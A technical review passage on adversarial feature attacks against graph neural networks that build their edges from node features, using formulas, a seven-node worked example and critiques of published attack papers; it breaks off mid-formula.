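# Adversarial attacks on graph neural networks whose edges are built from node features

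## Graphs built from features, and what an attacker can change

A graph neural network is a machine-learning model for graphs, which consist of objects (nodes) and links between some pairs of them (edges). Each node has a list of numbers, called its features. In a citation network, for instance, the nodes are scientific papers, the edges are citations, and the features record which words occur in each paper. The model combines the features of linked nodes to predict a property of each node, such as a paper's topic, or of the whole graph.

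In a citation graph, the edges are citations, which don't depend on the word counts used as node features. Other data, such as the point cloud from a laser scanner, come without edges. To run a graph neural network on these points, an engineer must first choose a rule for linking them, usually by distance. The network then processes the features, which also determine which nodes exchange information. An adversarial attack is a small, deliberate change to a model's input that makes the model fail. An attacker who moves a few scanned points changes both their features and which points are neighbours.

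### Message passing

Let a graph have $n$ nodes, and let $x_i$ be the row of features of node $i$. Stacking the rows gives the feature matrix $X$. The adjacency matrix $A$ has $n$ rows and $n$ columns, with $A_{ij}=1$ if an edge joins $i$ and $j$ and $A_{ij}=0$ otherwise; weighted edges can take other non-negative values. In one round of message passing every node averages its own features with those of its neighbours $N(i)$ and transforms the result:

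$$h_i = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\frac{1}{|N(i)|+1}\sum_{j\in N(i)\cup\{i\}} x_j W\Big)$$

Here $W$ is a matrix of weights learned in training, and ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. A node with three neighbours averages the features of four nodes, itself and its neighbours, and each contributes a quarter. If the node gains an edge, the new neighbour's features enter the average and each node contributes a fifth. The next round repeats the step with $h_i$ in place of $x_i$, so after $L$ rounds a node holds information from every node within $L$ steps (Bahi, 2026, *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains*).

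Most attack papers use the variant called the graph convolutional network (GCN), which weights the average by the nodes' degrees, the number of edges each node has. One layer is $H^{(l+1)}=\mathrm{ReLU}(\hat A H^{(l)}W^{(l)})$, with $H^{(0)}=X$ and $\hat A=\tilde D^{-1/2}(A+I)\tilde D^{-1/2}$. Adding the identity matrix $I$ links each node to itself, and $\tilde D$ holds the resulting degrees.

### Rules that turn features into edges

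A graph builder is a rule $A(X)$ that turns the feature matrix $X$ into edges or edge weights. Its output is a feature-dependent graph, whose edges change when the features change. A fixed graph, such as a citation network, comes as separate data, so changing the features does not change its edges.

The simplest construction is a threshold graph, in which $A_{ij}=1$ when $\lVert x_i-x_j\rVert\le r$ for a chosen radius $r$. The rule can also link pairs whose similarity score is above a set value; *Lecture Notes on Spectral Graph Methods* (2016) describes both versions. Whether an edge exists depends only on the two nodes it would connect. The number of neighbours can range from none for an isolated node to hundreds for a node in a crowded region.

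A kNN ("k nearest neighbours") graph avoids that imbalance by linking each node to the $k$ nodes closest to it. These links can be one-sided, since an outlier has $k$ nearest neighbours but may not be among the $k$ nearest neighbours of any other node. Ulrike von Luxburg's *A Tutorial on Spectral Clustering* (2007) points out that the definition therefore produces a directed graph. There are two usual ways to make it undirected. Keeping an edge when either node is among the other's $k$ nearest neighbours leaves every node with at least $k$ neighbours, and keeping it only when both are leaves every node with at most $k$, as *Laplacian Matrix for Dimensionality Reduction and Clustering* (2019) notes.

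Gaussian weights replace the yes-or-no decision with a number that falls off smoothly with distance:

$$A_{ij}=\exp\left(-\frac{\lVert x_i-x_j\rVert^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

Two nodes at distance $\sigma$ get a weight of about 0.37, and at three times that distance the weight is about 0.0001. These edges are soft, meaning that their weights vary continuously with the features and never jump between 0 and 1. However, the graph is dense. Erb (2026) notes in *Spectral clustering* that linking every pair produces $n(n-1)/2$ edges, which is about 50 million for 10,000 nodes. Practitioners therefore often keep only the $k$ nearest neighbours and put Gaussian weights on the remaining edges, which reintroduces jumps.

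In all these rules, a person chooses the measure of closeness, but it can also be learned by setting $A_{ij}=s_\phi(x_i,x_j)$ and fitting the parameters $\phi$ to data. One common form of learned similarity multiplies both feature vectors by a learned matrix $M$ and takes the cosine of the angle between $Mx_i$ and $Mx_j$. A threshold or a nearest-neighbour search then usually selects the edges.

Systems also differ in when they apply the rule. Some build the graph once from the input and use it in every layer. Others use layer-wise rebuilding, where layer $l$ uses the graph $A(H^{(l)})$ computed from that layer's internal features. Two points at opposite ends of a scan can then become neighbours in a later layer because the network represents them similarly there.

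Several kinds of models build graphs from their input features. Point-cloud networks such as DGCNN link each scanned point to its nearest neighbours. Image-patch networks such as Vision GNN cut a picture into squares and link each square to those with the most similar features. Label propagation spreads a few known labels along the edges to unlabelled examples. *Similarity Graphs in Machine Learning* (Hein and von Luxburg, 2007) lists it among the methods that use similarity graphs. Atomistic models, which predict the energies and forces in molecules and crystals, commonly link atoms within a cutoff radius, which is a threshold graph on positions.

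### Two versions of the attacker's problem

Write $f(X,A)$ for a model on a fixed graph and $f(X,A(X))$ for a model on a feature-dependent one. Let $\mathcal L$ be the loss, a number that grows as the prediction gets worse, let $y$ be the correct answer, and let $\mathcal B$ be the set of feature changes $\delta$ that the attacker can afford. On a fixed graph the attacker solves

$$\max_{\delta\in\mathcal B}\ \mathcal L\big(f(X+\delta,\,A),\,y\big)$$

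and on a feature-dependent graph

$$\max_{\delta\in\mathcal B}\ \mathcal L\big(f(X+\delta,\,A(X+\delta)),\,y\big).$$

A frozen-graph attack computes $\delta$ from the first expression, as if the original edges stayed in place. This is an approximation for a model that builds its own edges, and $\delta$ may do more or less damage than predicted once the edges are recomputed. A rebuilt-graph attack uses the second expression both to find $\delta$ and to evaluate it.

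A recent attack of the first type shows how much the distinction matters. In *A Separation Principle for Adversarial Attacks and Defense of Graph Neural Networks*, Mafi, Jafarpour and Pirani (2026) simplify an $L$-layer GCN by dropping the ReLU steps. A feature change $\delta$ then shifts the output by exactly $\hat A^L\delta W$, where $W$ is now the product of all the layers' weight matrices. They derive a closed form for the $\delta$ that maximises the size of this shift under a limit on $\delta$. It moves every node's features in the single direction that the weights amplify most, by an amount proportional to the square root of the node's degree, counting its link to itself. The attack needs no gradients. It beat two established attacks in all 20 of the paper's targeted comparisons on the citation networks Cora and CiteSeer, and ran up to about 70 times as fast as one of them.

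The derivation depends on $\hat A$ being the same before and after the change, which is true of citations. If the model rebuilds its graph, and $\hat A_\delta$ denotes the new normalised matrix, the shift in the same simplified network becomes

$$\hat A_\delta^L\,\delta\,W+\big(\hat A_\delta^L-\hat A^L\big)XW.$$

The second term contains the original features $X$, sent along different edges. A frozen-graph calculation omits this term. The degrees that the attacker uses to allocate the perturbation budget are also no longer constants, since $\delta$ can change them.

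An attacker who can only add or delete edges in a supplied graph gains nothing against a model that ignores those edges and computes its own from the node features. *GARNET* (2022) proposes a defence that rebuilds an attacked graph from its dominant spectral components. It also reports that a GCN on a kNN graph of the node features has the same accuracy before and after an edge attack, because the attack doesn't change the features. However, accuracy was much lower on the kNN graph than on the graph the defence produced. The protection also holds only if the attacker cannot change the features.

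### Timing, knowledge, goals and budgets

Evasion attacks change the inputs of a trained model. Poisoning attacks change the training data, so the attacker has to maximise the loss of the parameters $\theta^*$ that training will produce from the altered data. When the graph is built from node features, poisoning those features also changes the edges used in training.

Jin, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graphs*, sort attackers by what they know. A white-box attacker has the model's parameters, the data and the labels. A gray-box attacker has the training data and labels but not the parameters, so they train a substitute model and design the attack against it. A black-box attacker has neither parameters nor training labels and can only query the model for outputs. A targeted attack aims at chosen nodes, while an untargeted attack tries to lower overall accuracy.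 An attacker can affect a target node without changing it, because message passing carries changes from its neighbours.

The survey by Jin and colleagues defines a feature attack as one that alters features "while maintaining the graph structure", so the definition assumes a fixed graph.

The budget is the limit on how much the attacker may change. For binary features, such as the presence or absence of a word, it is usually a count of flipped entries. For continuous features, it may cap the change at each node, or cap the Frobenius norm of $\delta$, the square root of the sum of all squared changes. A cap on the total lets the attacker concentrate the whole change on one node and move it a long way, which a cap per node forbids. Some papers also restrict which elements the attacker can touch. *Exact Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Incremental Constraint Solving* (2025) defines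 robustness using a set of "fragile" edges and three numerical budgets. *The Confidence Trap* (2026) argues that a bank fraudster can easily fake transactions, which are edges, but will struggle to alter a feature such as a customer's age. In a feature-dependent graph, the edges have no budget of their own, so only the feature change counts against the limit, however much rewiring it causes.

Attackers can also add nodes. *PEANUT* (2026) presents such injection attacks as the more practical threat because they don't alter the original structure. The original structure does stay intact in a fixed graph, and in a threshold graph, where each edge depends only on the two nodes it joins. But in a kNN graph, a new node placed close to an existing one enters that node's list of $k$ nearest neighbours and displaces the farthest node on it.

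### From Nettack to a 2026 benchmark

Research on attacks against graph neural networks began to grow quickly in 2018 with *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data* (Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann, 2018), which introduced Nettack. Nettack changes both edges and binary features to make a GCN misclassify one chosen node. The total number of flipped edges and features may not exceed a budget $\Delta$, but edges and features have separate tests for whether a change would look suspicious. Edge changes must leave the degree distribution statistically almost the same, and Nettack may add a word to a paper only if that word has occurred often enough alongside the words already there.

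The search is greedy. At each step Nettack scores every permitted edge flip and every permitted feature flip on a GCN without its ReLU steps, makes the best one, and continues until the budget runs out. The feature scores are cheap to compute. For target node $v$, flipping feature $i$ of node $u$ changes the margin between a wrong class $c$ and the original class $c_0$ by an amount of size

$$\big|[\hat A^2]_{vu}\,(W_{ic}-W_{ic_0})\big|,$$

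and, as Zügner and colleagues remark, every entry of $X$ acts independently of the others. In a graph built from word counts that independence would disappear, because one flipped word could give a paper different neighbours and so alter the value of every later flip.

*Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks via Meta Learning* (Zügner and Günnemann, 2019) introduced Metattack, which poisons a graph to lower accuracy across the whole graph. It treats the adjacency matrix as a hyperparameter, computes the gradient of the attacker's loss through the training run, and repeatedly adds or removes the edge with the highest gradient-based score. Networks trained on the poisoned graph could be less accurate than a simple baseline that ignores edges. Metattack holds the features constant, though Zügner and Günnemann say it can easily be extended to change them.

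Both methods are now dated, but Nettack is still a standard attack to test against. *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* (Ngo, Alom et al., 2026) compared seven attacks on four undefended architectures and a range of defended ones. The study used 453,461 training runs, most of them to tune the models properly, a step that earlier evaluations often skipped. The attacks were targeted and gray-box, with $\Delta$ from 1 to 5, and the researchers scored each one both as evasion and as poisoning. With a single change on Cora, Nettack made a GCN misclassify 29.6% of target nodes in the evasion setting and 33.5% in the poisoning setting. Against GNNGuard, a defence that gives less weight to edges between dissimilar nodes, the figures fell to 6.8% and 7.5%. On graphs where linked nodes tend to share a class, a naive baseline that picks edges by node degree and features, with no optimisation,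 did better than the more elaborate attacks in 19 of 45 defended evasion settings.

All six datasets in the benchmark come with predefined edges. Ngo and colleagues ran feature attacks only on undefended models, so GNNGuard, whose edge weights depend on the features, was not tested against them. They found that the ranking of methods largely matched the one for edge attacks, and left a fuller study for later. The feature attacks succeeded on 94.9% of low-degree target nodes and 11.9% of high-degree ones. An attacker who changes only features cannot alter the degrees in a citation network. In a kNN graph, the designer's choice of $k$ sets a minimum degree, but the attacker can change which nodes are neighbours, so the protection that a high degree gives on Cora may not carry over.

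## How a change in features rewires the graph

An attacker who changes a node's features in a feature-dependent graph changes the messages that the node sends, and may also change which nodes receive them. Write $A$ for the original edges $A(X)$ and $A_\delta$ for the rebuilt edges $A(X+\delta)$. The total effect of $\delta$ on the output is the sum of two parts:

$$f(X+\delta,A_\delta)-f(X,A)=\underbrace{f(X+\delta,A)-f(X,A)}_{\text{message effect}}+\underbrace{f(X+\delta,A_\delta)-f(X+\delta,A)}_{\text{edge effect}}$$

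A frozen-graph attack computes only the message effect. The edge effect is the further change from running the graph builder again, and it can add to or cancel the message effect.

In a GCN without its ReLU steps, the edge effect splits once more. Write $P$ for $\hat A^L$ and $P_\delta$ for the same matrix after rebuilding. The output shifts by

$$\big[P\delta+(P_\delta-P)X+(P_\delta-P)\delta\big]W.$$

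The first term is the message effect, and the second carries the original features along the new edges. The third is an interaction, which is zero unless the features and the edges both change. It can cancel the first term completely.

### Seven nodes on a line

In a small example, seven nodes have one feature each. The target's feature is 1.0, and the other nodes have 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 1.45, 1.6 and 1.7. A threshold graph joins nodes whose features differ by at most 0.5. The model averages the target's feature with those of its neighbours and outputs "high" if the mean is above 1.2, and "low" otherwise. The target's neighbours are 0.6 and 1.45, so before any attack, the mean is $(1.0+0.6+1.45)/3=1.017$ and the output is "low".

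Now the attacker moves the target to 1.12. If the model keeps the original edges, the mean rises to 1.057, which is still below 1.2. If the model rebuilds its edges, the target loses its link to 0.6 and gains one to 1.6, so the mean becomes $(1.12+1.45+1.6)/3=1.39$ and the output changes to "high".

| Other node | Distance from 1.00 | Edge? | Edge margin | Distance from 1.12 | Edge? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
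| 0.20 | 0.80 | no | 0.30 | 0.92 | no |
| 0.40 | 0.60 | no | 0.10 | 0.72 | no |
| 0.60 | 0.40 | yes | 0.10 | 0.52 | no |
| 1.45 | 0.45 | yes | 0.05 | 0.33 | yes |
| 1.60 | 0.60 | no | 0.10 | 0.48 | yes |
| 1.70 | 0.70 | no | 0.20 | 0.58 | no |

The message effect accounts for 0.04 of the total rise of 0.373, and the edge effect accounts for the rest. The attacker would have to move the target by more than 0.55 to flip the output on the frozen graph, but just over 0.10 is enough on the rebuilt graph.

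The same example shows how rebuilding the graph can block an attack. Suppose the attacker leaves the target unchanged and moves its neighbour from 1.45 to 2.1. With fixed edges, the mean is 1.233 and the attack succeeds. With rebuilding, the moved node is 1.1 away from the target, so the builder cuts the edge, the target never receives the changed message, and the mean is 0.8. In the three-term formula, the message term of $+0.217$ and the interaction term of $-0.217$ cancel, leaving only the effect of losing the old neighbour. Moving this node to any other position would also fail, because it loses its edge above 1.5, and at 1.5 the mean is only 1.033.

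A frozen-graph calculation can also get the direction of the attack wrong. Raising the neighbour at 0.6 raises the frozen mean, so a frozen-graph attack pushes that node up and must move it by more than 0.55 to succeed. On the rebuilt graph, lowering the node by 0.11, to 0.49, is enough, because it then loses its edge to the target and the mean of the two remaining nodes is 1.225.

An attacker can also flip the target's output by moving nodes that start with no link to it. On the frozen graph, moving the nodes at 1.6 and 1.7 has no effect on the target, because neither is its neighbour and this model has a single round of message passing. On the rebuilt graph, moving them by 0.1 and 0.2, so that both sit at 1.5, brings them within range of the target. The mean over five nodes is then 1.21, which flips the output.

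These numbers follow from a formula. If the average over $m$ nodes is $\mu$, adding a neighbour with feature $x_j$ changes it by $(x_j-\mu)/(m+1)$, and removing one changes it by $(\mu-x_j)/(m-1)$. Changing an edge therefore helps the attacker most when the node at its other end is far from the current mean and the target has few neighbours. A threshold graph limits that distance, since every neighbour is within $r$ of the target.

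Xu, Lanier and colleagues (2024), in *Attacks on Node Attributes in Graph Neural Networks*, ran a frozen-graph attack on a threshold graph of this kind. They took texts from HellaSwag, a set of sentence-completion questions, turned each text into 768 numbers with the language model BERT, and linked texts whose cosine similarity exceeded a threshold. The attack changed the features of the highest-degree nodes by repeated gradient steps, without changing the edges. Test accuracy without an attack was between 92.4% and 98.5%, depending on the experiment. It was 83.3% with a cap of 0.1 on the Euclidean size of each node's change, and 30.3% with a cap of 0.1 on the change to each of the 768 numbers. The second cap is far looser, since it permits a change of Euclidean size up to 2.77.

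These figures don't show how the full system would behave if the builder reran after the attack. The attack procedure never recomputes the similarities, and changes large enough to cut accuracy to 30% may well be large enough to cross many edge margins. A high-degree node is a good target on a frozen graph because its changed message reaches many neighbours, but a large change could cut those edges, as happened to the node at 2.1. The test set also seems to have been tiny. The HellaSwag test accuracies that Xu and colleagues report with and without this attack are all multiples of 1/66, so a single text probably accounts for about 1.5 percentage points.

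### Slopes for soft edges, jumps for hard ones

Most attacks on neural networks follow the gradient, the slope of the loss with respect to each input. If the edges are soft, the chain rule gives the full slope for node $i$:

$$\frac{d\mathcal L}{dx_i}=\frac{\partial\mathcal L}{\partial x_i}\bigg|_{A\ \text{fixed}}+\sum_{j\neq i}\frac{\partial\mathcal L}{\partial A_{ij}}\,\frac{\partial A_{ij}}{\partial x_i}$$

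The first term is the message effect of a very small change and the sum is its edge effect. (The interaction disappears, because it is a product of two small quantities.) For Gaussian weights with scale $\sigma$, the last factor is

$$\frac{\partial A_{ij}}{\partial x_i}=-\frac{2}{\sigma^2}\,(x_i-x_j)\,A_{ij}.$$

The gradient of an edge weight with respect to a node's features is largest in magnitude when the two nodes are $\sigma/\sqrt2$ apart. It is zero for identical nodes and nearly zero for distant ones, so it gives an attack almost no information about links to nodes $3\sigma$ or $4\sigma$ away.

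Replacing the threshold in the seven-node example with Gaussian weights and $\sigma=0.5$ makes the comparison concrete. The target now takes a weighted average $\mu$ over all seven nodes, in which its own weight is 1 and the weights sum to $S=2.66$. The slope of this average with respect to the target's feature is

$$\frac{d\mu}{dx_t}=\frac1S\Big[1+\frac{2}{\sigma^2}\sum_{j\neq t}A_{tj}\,(x_j-\mu)(x_j-x_t)\Big]=0.38+1.39.$$

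The message contributes 0.38 to the slope and the edges contribute 1.39, more than three times as much. Moving the target up gives more weight to the nodes above it and less to those below, and both changes raise the average. Starting from $\mu=1.010$, the slope predicts an average of 1.222 after a move of 0.12. The true value is 1.212, so the gradient gives a close estimate here. The move flips this model's output too.

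With a hard threshold, $A_{ij}$ is 0 or 1 and stays constant until the distance crosses $r$. Its derivative is therefore zero everywhere except at the crossing, where it doesn't exist. The sum in the chain rule vanishes, leaving only the gradient of the frozen graph. In the original example, the slope stays at 1/3 from the starting point until the target reaches 1.10. The mean rises gradually to 1.05, then jumps to 1.383 just beyond 1.10. The gradient at 1.0 contains no information about this jump. An attack on a hard graph builder therefore needs another way to find out what happens beyond the jumps, such as a smooth substitute for the builder.

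The edge margin is how much the distance between two nodes must change before their edge flips. Moving one node by $\lVert\delta_i\rVert$ changes its distance to any other node by at most $\lVert\delta_i\rVert$, and if both nodes move, their distance changes by at most $\lVert\delta_i\rVert+\lVert\delta_j\rVert$. An edge whose margin exceeds this bound cannot flip, which later helps prove robustness. An edge with a small margin may not flip either, because the direction of the move also matters. The target's link to 1.45 has the smallest margin in the table, 0.05, but an upward move brings the two nodes closer and widens that margin to 0.17.

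### Which edges can change

Each edge of a threshold graph depends only on the two nodes it joins, so changing the features of one node out of $n$ can add or remove at most $n-1$ edges, all attached to that node. The weights on other edges can still change, because a GCN's edge weights depend on node degrees. If the changed node gains an edge to node $i$, the weights on $i$'s existing edges fall slightly.

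A kNN graph has no such locality, because a moved node can displace others from a list just as an injected one can. With the same seven nodes and $k=2$, the target's list holds 0.6 and 1.45, as before. If the attacker moves the node at 1.6 to 1.35, it becomes the target's nearest neighbour and pushes 1.45 off the list, so the link between 1.0 and 1.45 disappears although neither node moved. The mean falls to 0.983. In the threshold graph, the same move adds a neighbour without removing one, and the mean rises to 1.10.

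When a node leaves a target's list of $k$ nearest neighbours, the next nearest node takes its place, so an attacker can't isolate a target in a kNN graph by moving its neighbours away. The replacement may be very far from the target, since a kNN graph sets no maximum distance between neighbours. With a single feature, one moved node can enter at most $2k$ lists, $k$ on each side of its new position, and this limit rises steeply as features are added.

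Builders also differ in which feature changes leave the graph unchanged. Adding the same vector to every node's features preserves all distances, so distance-based threshold and kNN graphs stay the same and the frozen-graph calculation is exact. With cosine similarity, multiplying one node's features by a positive number preserves its angles to all other nodes, so its edges stay the same. An attacker who knows the builder can use such changes to alter the messages without the risk that rebuilding the graph will block the attack.

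### Reachable edge sets

An attacker who edits a supplied graph can flip any pair, one at a time, and pays for each flip. Moving the target to 1.25, by contrast, removes one edge and adds two for the price of a single feature change. But the attacker can only obtain edge sets that the builder produces for some permitted feature matrix, the set

$$\{A(X+\delta):\delta\in\mathcal B\}.$$

The graphs that feature changes can produce may be a small fraction of all graphs. The target in the example has six potential neighbours, and so 64 possible sets of neighbours, but sliding it along the whole line, with no limit on the distance, produces only 12 of them. The set that contains only 1.45 is not one of the 12, although an attacker who could edit edges would reach it with a single deletion and flip the output. The set that contains only 1.7 does occur, but only when the target lies between 2.1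 and 2.2, past all the other nodes. Getting there takes a move of more than 1.10, eleven times the smallest move that succeeds as an attack on the target.

Some graphs are geometrically impossible, whichever nodes move. With one feature, no threshold graph has a node linked to three others that have no links among themselves. Two of the three would have to lie on the same side of that node, each within $r$ of it, so they would be within $r$ of each other and therefore linked. More features relax this restriction. With $n-1$ features, all $n$ nodes can sit at nearly the distance $r$ from one another, and small adjustments can then put each pair just inside or just outside the threshold. Every edge set is therefore possible in principle, though the attack budget may be too small to reach any of them from the actual data.

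This also means that edge budgets and feature budgets don't convert into each other at a fixed rate. An attacker can cut the target's edge to 0.6 by moving the neighbour just over 0.10, but can't cut only that edge by moving the target.

### Allocating a budget by degree

Several results for fixed graphs describe how best to spend a feature budget, and rebuilding affects each of them differently. In the closed-form attack of Mafi and colleagues, let $\tilde d_i$ be the degree of node $i$ including its link to itself, $\gamma$ the limit on the sum of squared changes, and $w_1$ the direction that the weights amplify most. The optimal change is

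$$\delta_i=\sqrt{\frac{\gamma}{\sum_k\tilde d_k}}\;\sqrt{\tilde d_i}\;w_1^{\top}.$$

The paper's abstract describes this allocation as "degree-proportional", but in the theorem it is proportional to $\sqrt{\tilde d_i}$. The square root comes from the eigenvectors of $\hat A$, the patterns over the nodes that one round of message passing only rescales. The largest eigenvalue of $\hat A$ is 1, and the entries of its eigenvector are proportional to $\sqrt{\tilde d_i}$. In a connected graph every other pattern shrinks with each round, so only a change spread in this way reaches the output at full strength. The squared size of the largest possible shift is $\lambda_1\gamma$, where $\lambda_1$ is the largest eigenvalue of $WW^\top$. The graph determines how much each node moves and the weights determine the direction, an independence that Mafi and colleagues call the separation principle. In their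 experiments, replacing either the allocation or the direction with a random choice cut the damage by a factor of four to five on graphs with continuous features.

Mafi and colleagues' proof does not explain the attack's success on three networks of web pages. They report a largest eigenvalue between 2.23 and 2.30 for these networks, but a matrix of the form they define can't have an eigenvalue above 1.

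On a feature-dependent graph the degrees are no longer constants, and the natural guess is that the allocation breaks down. For builders based on distance it often survives. Set $c=\sqrt{\gamma/\sum_k\tilde d_k}$. After the attack, the difference between two nodes is

$$x_i-x_j+c\,\big(\sqrt{\tilde d_i}-\sqrt{\tilde d_j}\big)\,w_1^\top,$$

so their distance changes by at most $c\,|\sqrt{\tilde d_i}-\sqrt{\tilde d_j}|$. Nodes of equal degree keep their distance exactly. If all degrees are equal, the attack shifts every node by the same vector and the builder returns the same graph. The predicted damage then occurs in full, and the best rebuilt-graph attack does at least as much. With unequal degrees the edges at risk are those between nodes of very different degree. In a graph of 1,000 nodes with an average $\tilde d$ of 10 and $\sqrt\gamma=10$, $c$ is 0.1. A node with $\tilde d=25$ moves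 by 0.5 and one with $\tilde d=4$ by 0.2, so an edge between them is safe if its margin exceeds 0.3. None of this makes the allocation optimal on a rebuilt graph, where other changes of the same total size may gain more by rewiring.

The targeted version, which aims to change the output for one node $t$, does worse. Mafi and colleagues replace the square roots of the degrees with $t$'s column of $\hat A^L$, which measures how strongly each node influences $t$. A node more than $L$ steps from $t$ has a zero in this column and receives none of the budget. The nodes at 1.6 and 1.7 in the seven-node example would receive nothing, although moving them by 0.1 and 0.2 flips the output.

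Ma, Deng and Mei (2021), in *Adversarial Attack on Graph Neural Networks as An Influence Maximization Problem*, rely on fixed influence in a similar way. Their attacker sees neither the model's parameters nor its predictions, chooses a small set $S$ of nodes, and adds the same vector to the features of each. For a network that averages over neighbours, and under a simplifying assumption about ReLU, the prediction for node $j$ becomes wrong when

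$$\sum_{i\in S}B_{ji}>\theta_j.$$

$B_{ji}$ is the probability that a random walk of $L$ steps starting at $j$ ends at $i$, and $\theta_j$ is the lead of the correct class at $j$ divided by how strongly the added vector reduces that lead. The influences of the chosen nodes add up. If the unknown thresholds follow suitable distributions, the expected number of errors shows diminishing returns as $S$ grows, and a greedy search finds a near-optimal set. Ma, Deng and Mei's attacks lowered the accuracy of three popular architectures more than the baseline attacks did.

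When the model rebuilds its graph, $B$ depends on $S$ and on the added vector. Choosing one more node can change the influence of those already chosen, so neither the simple sum nor the argument for greedy search applies directly. Rebuilding the graph also weakens the threat model's limit on node degree. Ma, Deng and Mei bar the attacker from nodes above a certain degree because they consider such important nodes hard to control. In a threshold graph, however, the attacker can pick a node with few neighbours and move it into a crowded region of feature space, where it gains many.

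### Imitating edge changes with feature changes

Since feature changes and edge changes both alter what a node receives, one might ask whether the first can do everything that the second can. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Enhanced Robustness in Unsupervised Graph Representation Learning*, state a theorem to this effect for the simplified network $\hat A^KX\Theta$, a GCN with $K$ layers and no ReLU steps whose weight matrices form one matrix $\Theta$. For any change to the edges, which turns $\hat A$ into $\hat A'$, there is supposed to be a feature change on the original graph that gives the same output:

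$$\Delta X=(\hat A^{+})^K(\hat A')^KX-X$$

The symbol $\hat A^+$ denotes the pseudo-inverse, a substitute for the inverse that exists for every matrix. Inserting $X+\Delta X$ into the network gives $\hat A^K(\hat A^+)^K(\hat A')^KX\Theta$. If $\hat A$ is invertible, the first two factors cancel and the proof works. Otherwise, they project the result onto the outputs that the original graph can produce, and the theorem can fail.

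Two nodes joined only to each other are a counterexample. Each averages the features of both, so their outputs are equal whatever the features are. Cutting the edge lets the outputs differ, which no feature change can do while the edge remains. The same is true of any two joined nodes that share all their other neighbours. This is common in threshold graphs, because nodes that lie close together tend to be within the threshold distance of the same other nodes. The seven-node graph has two such pairs, 0.2 with 0.4 and 1.6 with 1.7.

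Wang and colleagues also tested the idea on Cora. They changed edges at random and searched for feature changes on the original graph that reproduced the new outputs. For a GCN, the mean squared difference between the two sets of outputs fell from 0.30 to 0.01. They ran the same experiment on three other architectures and concluded that the similarity extends to GNNs in general. This is good evidence that feature changes can approximately reproduce the effect of random edge changes. It is weaker evidence for edge changes chosen by an attacker. Also, neither the theorem nor the search limits the size of $\Delta X$, whereas the attacks that Wang and colleagues use in training cap it for each node.

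The feature change needed to imitate an edge deletion can be large. In the seven-node example, deleting the target's edge to 0.6 gives a mean of 1.225. To get the same mean on the frozen graph by moving the target, the attacker has to raise it by 0.625, to 1.625. If the model rebuilds its edges, this imitation fails, because the target's neighbours are then 1.45, 1.6 and 1.7, and the mean is 1.594 instead of 1.225. A feature change can imitate an edge deletion in this way only if the builder still produces the same graph. But when the model rebuilds its edges, the attacker also has less need of imitation, since moving the node at 0.6 by just over 0.10 makes the builder delete the edge.

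### Are joint attacks stronger?

A feature change that crosses an edge margin also changes the graph's edges. Ma, Trivedi and Koutra (2026) argue in *GRAPHTEXTACK* that attacking features and edges together is especially harmful, which bears directly on feature-dependent graphs, although they study a different setting. Their attack adds new nodes to the training data of models that use a language model to turn each node's text into features. The attacker sees only the attacked model's predictions. An evolutionary search chooses each new node's links and the class from which its features are drawn, so edges and features are chosen separately.

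To explain why joint attacks should win, Ma, Trivedi and Koutra write $d_E$ for the size of the edge change and $d_X$ for the size of the feature change, and approximate the loss of accuracy by

$$L_Ed_E+L_Xd_X+\gamma\,d_Ed_X,$$

where $L_E$ and $L_X$ measure the model's sensitivity to each kind of change and $\gamma>0$ is now the strength of their interaction. They conclude that the best joint attack does strictly more damage than the best attack of either single kind, and that this holds under any fixed total budget.

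The proof doesn't support the conclusion. It assumes that the model is Lipschitz-continuous, meaning that its output changes by at most a constant times the change in its input. This gives an upper bound on the change in output, but adding a positive term to the bound may leave the actual change the same. For example, a model that gives the same output for every input satisfies the bound for any positive constants, and no attack can harm it. The seven-node example shows the same problem in a model whose output does depend on its input. Moving the neighbour at 1.45 to 2.1 flips the output if the edge stays in place. If the edge is also deleted, $d_E$ and $d_X$ are both positive and the bound is higher, yet the attack fails. Moreover, a larger change in output lowers accuracy only if it moves a prediction across a decision boundary.

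Suppose, generously, that the expression is exact. If the attacker has a separate allowance for each kind of change, the joint attack wins, simply because it spends both. Under a shared budget $d_E+d_X=b$, a single-kind attack achieves $b\max(L_E,L_X)$. Shifting a little of the budget to the weaker kind loses $|L_E-L_X|$ per unit and gains $\gamma b$ per unit from the interaction. A joint attack is therefore better only when

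$$\gamma b>|L_E-L_X|.$$

With $L_E=2$, $L_X=1$ and $\gamma=1$, a budget of 2 gives 4 for edges alone and 4.25 for the best mixture. A budget of 0.5 gives 1.0 for edges alone and 0.81 for an even split. Even on this reading, then, the claim does not hold for every fixed budget. It fails for small budgets, where the approximation is supposed to hold.

GraphTextack's experiments show an effective attack, but they can't fill the gap. On Cora, adding nodes equal to 5% of the graph lowered accuracy from 80.95% to 62.02% for one of the two target models, while the best competing method lowered it to 62.59%. On the WikiCS network, a rival attack did slightly better at two of the three budgets reported for that model. The competing methods differ from GraphTextack in how they search, what information they use, and what they change. The ablations by Ma, Trivedi and Koutra remove parts of the search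 and its scoring function, but none compares the full attack with a version that optimises only edges or only features.

In a feature-dependent graph, the feature change determines both $d_E$ and $d_X$, so the attacker can't set them separately. The sign of their interaction depends on where the moved node ends up. The interaction was negative for the neighbour moved to 2.1, because the builder removed the edge that would have carried its new message. For the nodes moved from 1.6 and 1.7 to 1.5, the new edges carried the changed features to the target, but these were slightly lower than the original values. If the attacker could add those two edges without moving the nodes, the mean would be 1.27 instead of 1.21.

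## Computing an attack through a discrete choice of neighbours

Neural-network libraries compute gradients by automatic differentiation. They record every operation the model performs, then apply the chain rule backwards from the loss to the inputs. Multiplications and ReLU steps pass a gradient back, but the choice of neighbours doesn't. A kNN builder sorts the distances and returns the positions of the $k$ smallest, say nodes 4, 17 and 52, and these node numbers can't be differentiated. A threshold builder outputs 0 or 1, which passes no gradient back either. In both cases the library treats the selected neighbours as constants.

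The result is the gradient of the frozen graph, which is correct up to the next edge flip but gives no information about what happens after it. This is easy to miss because the code runs without an error and the message effect still supplies a normal-looking gradient. The attack raises the loss and stops at a plausible level of damage, but it does not search for the further damage that rewiring could cause.

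If the selected edges carry weights, those weights do pass a gradient back. Brown, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *GLL*, derive the exact gradient through a kNN graph, so that an image network can learn features that suit label propagation. Their weights are

$$w_{ij}=\exp\left(-\frac{4\lVert x_i-x_j\rVert^2}{\rho_i\rho_j}\right),$$

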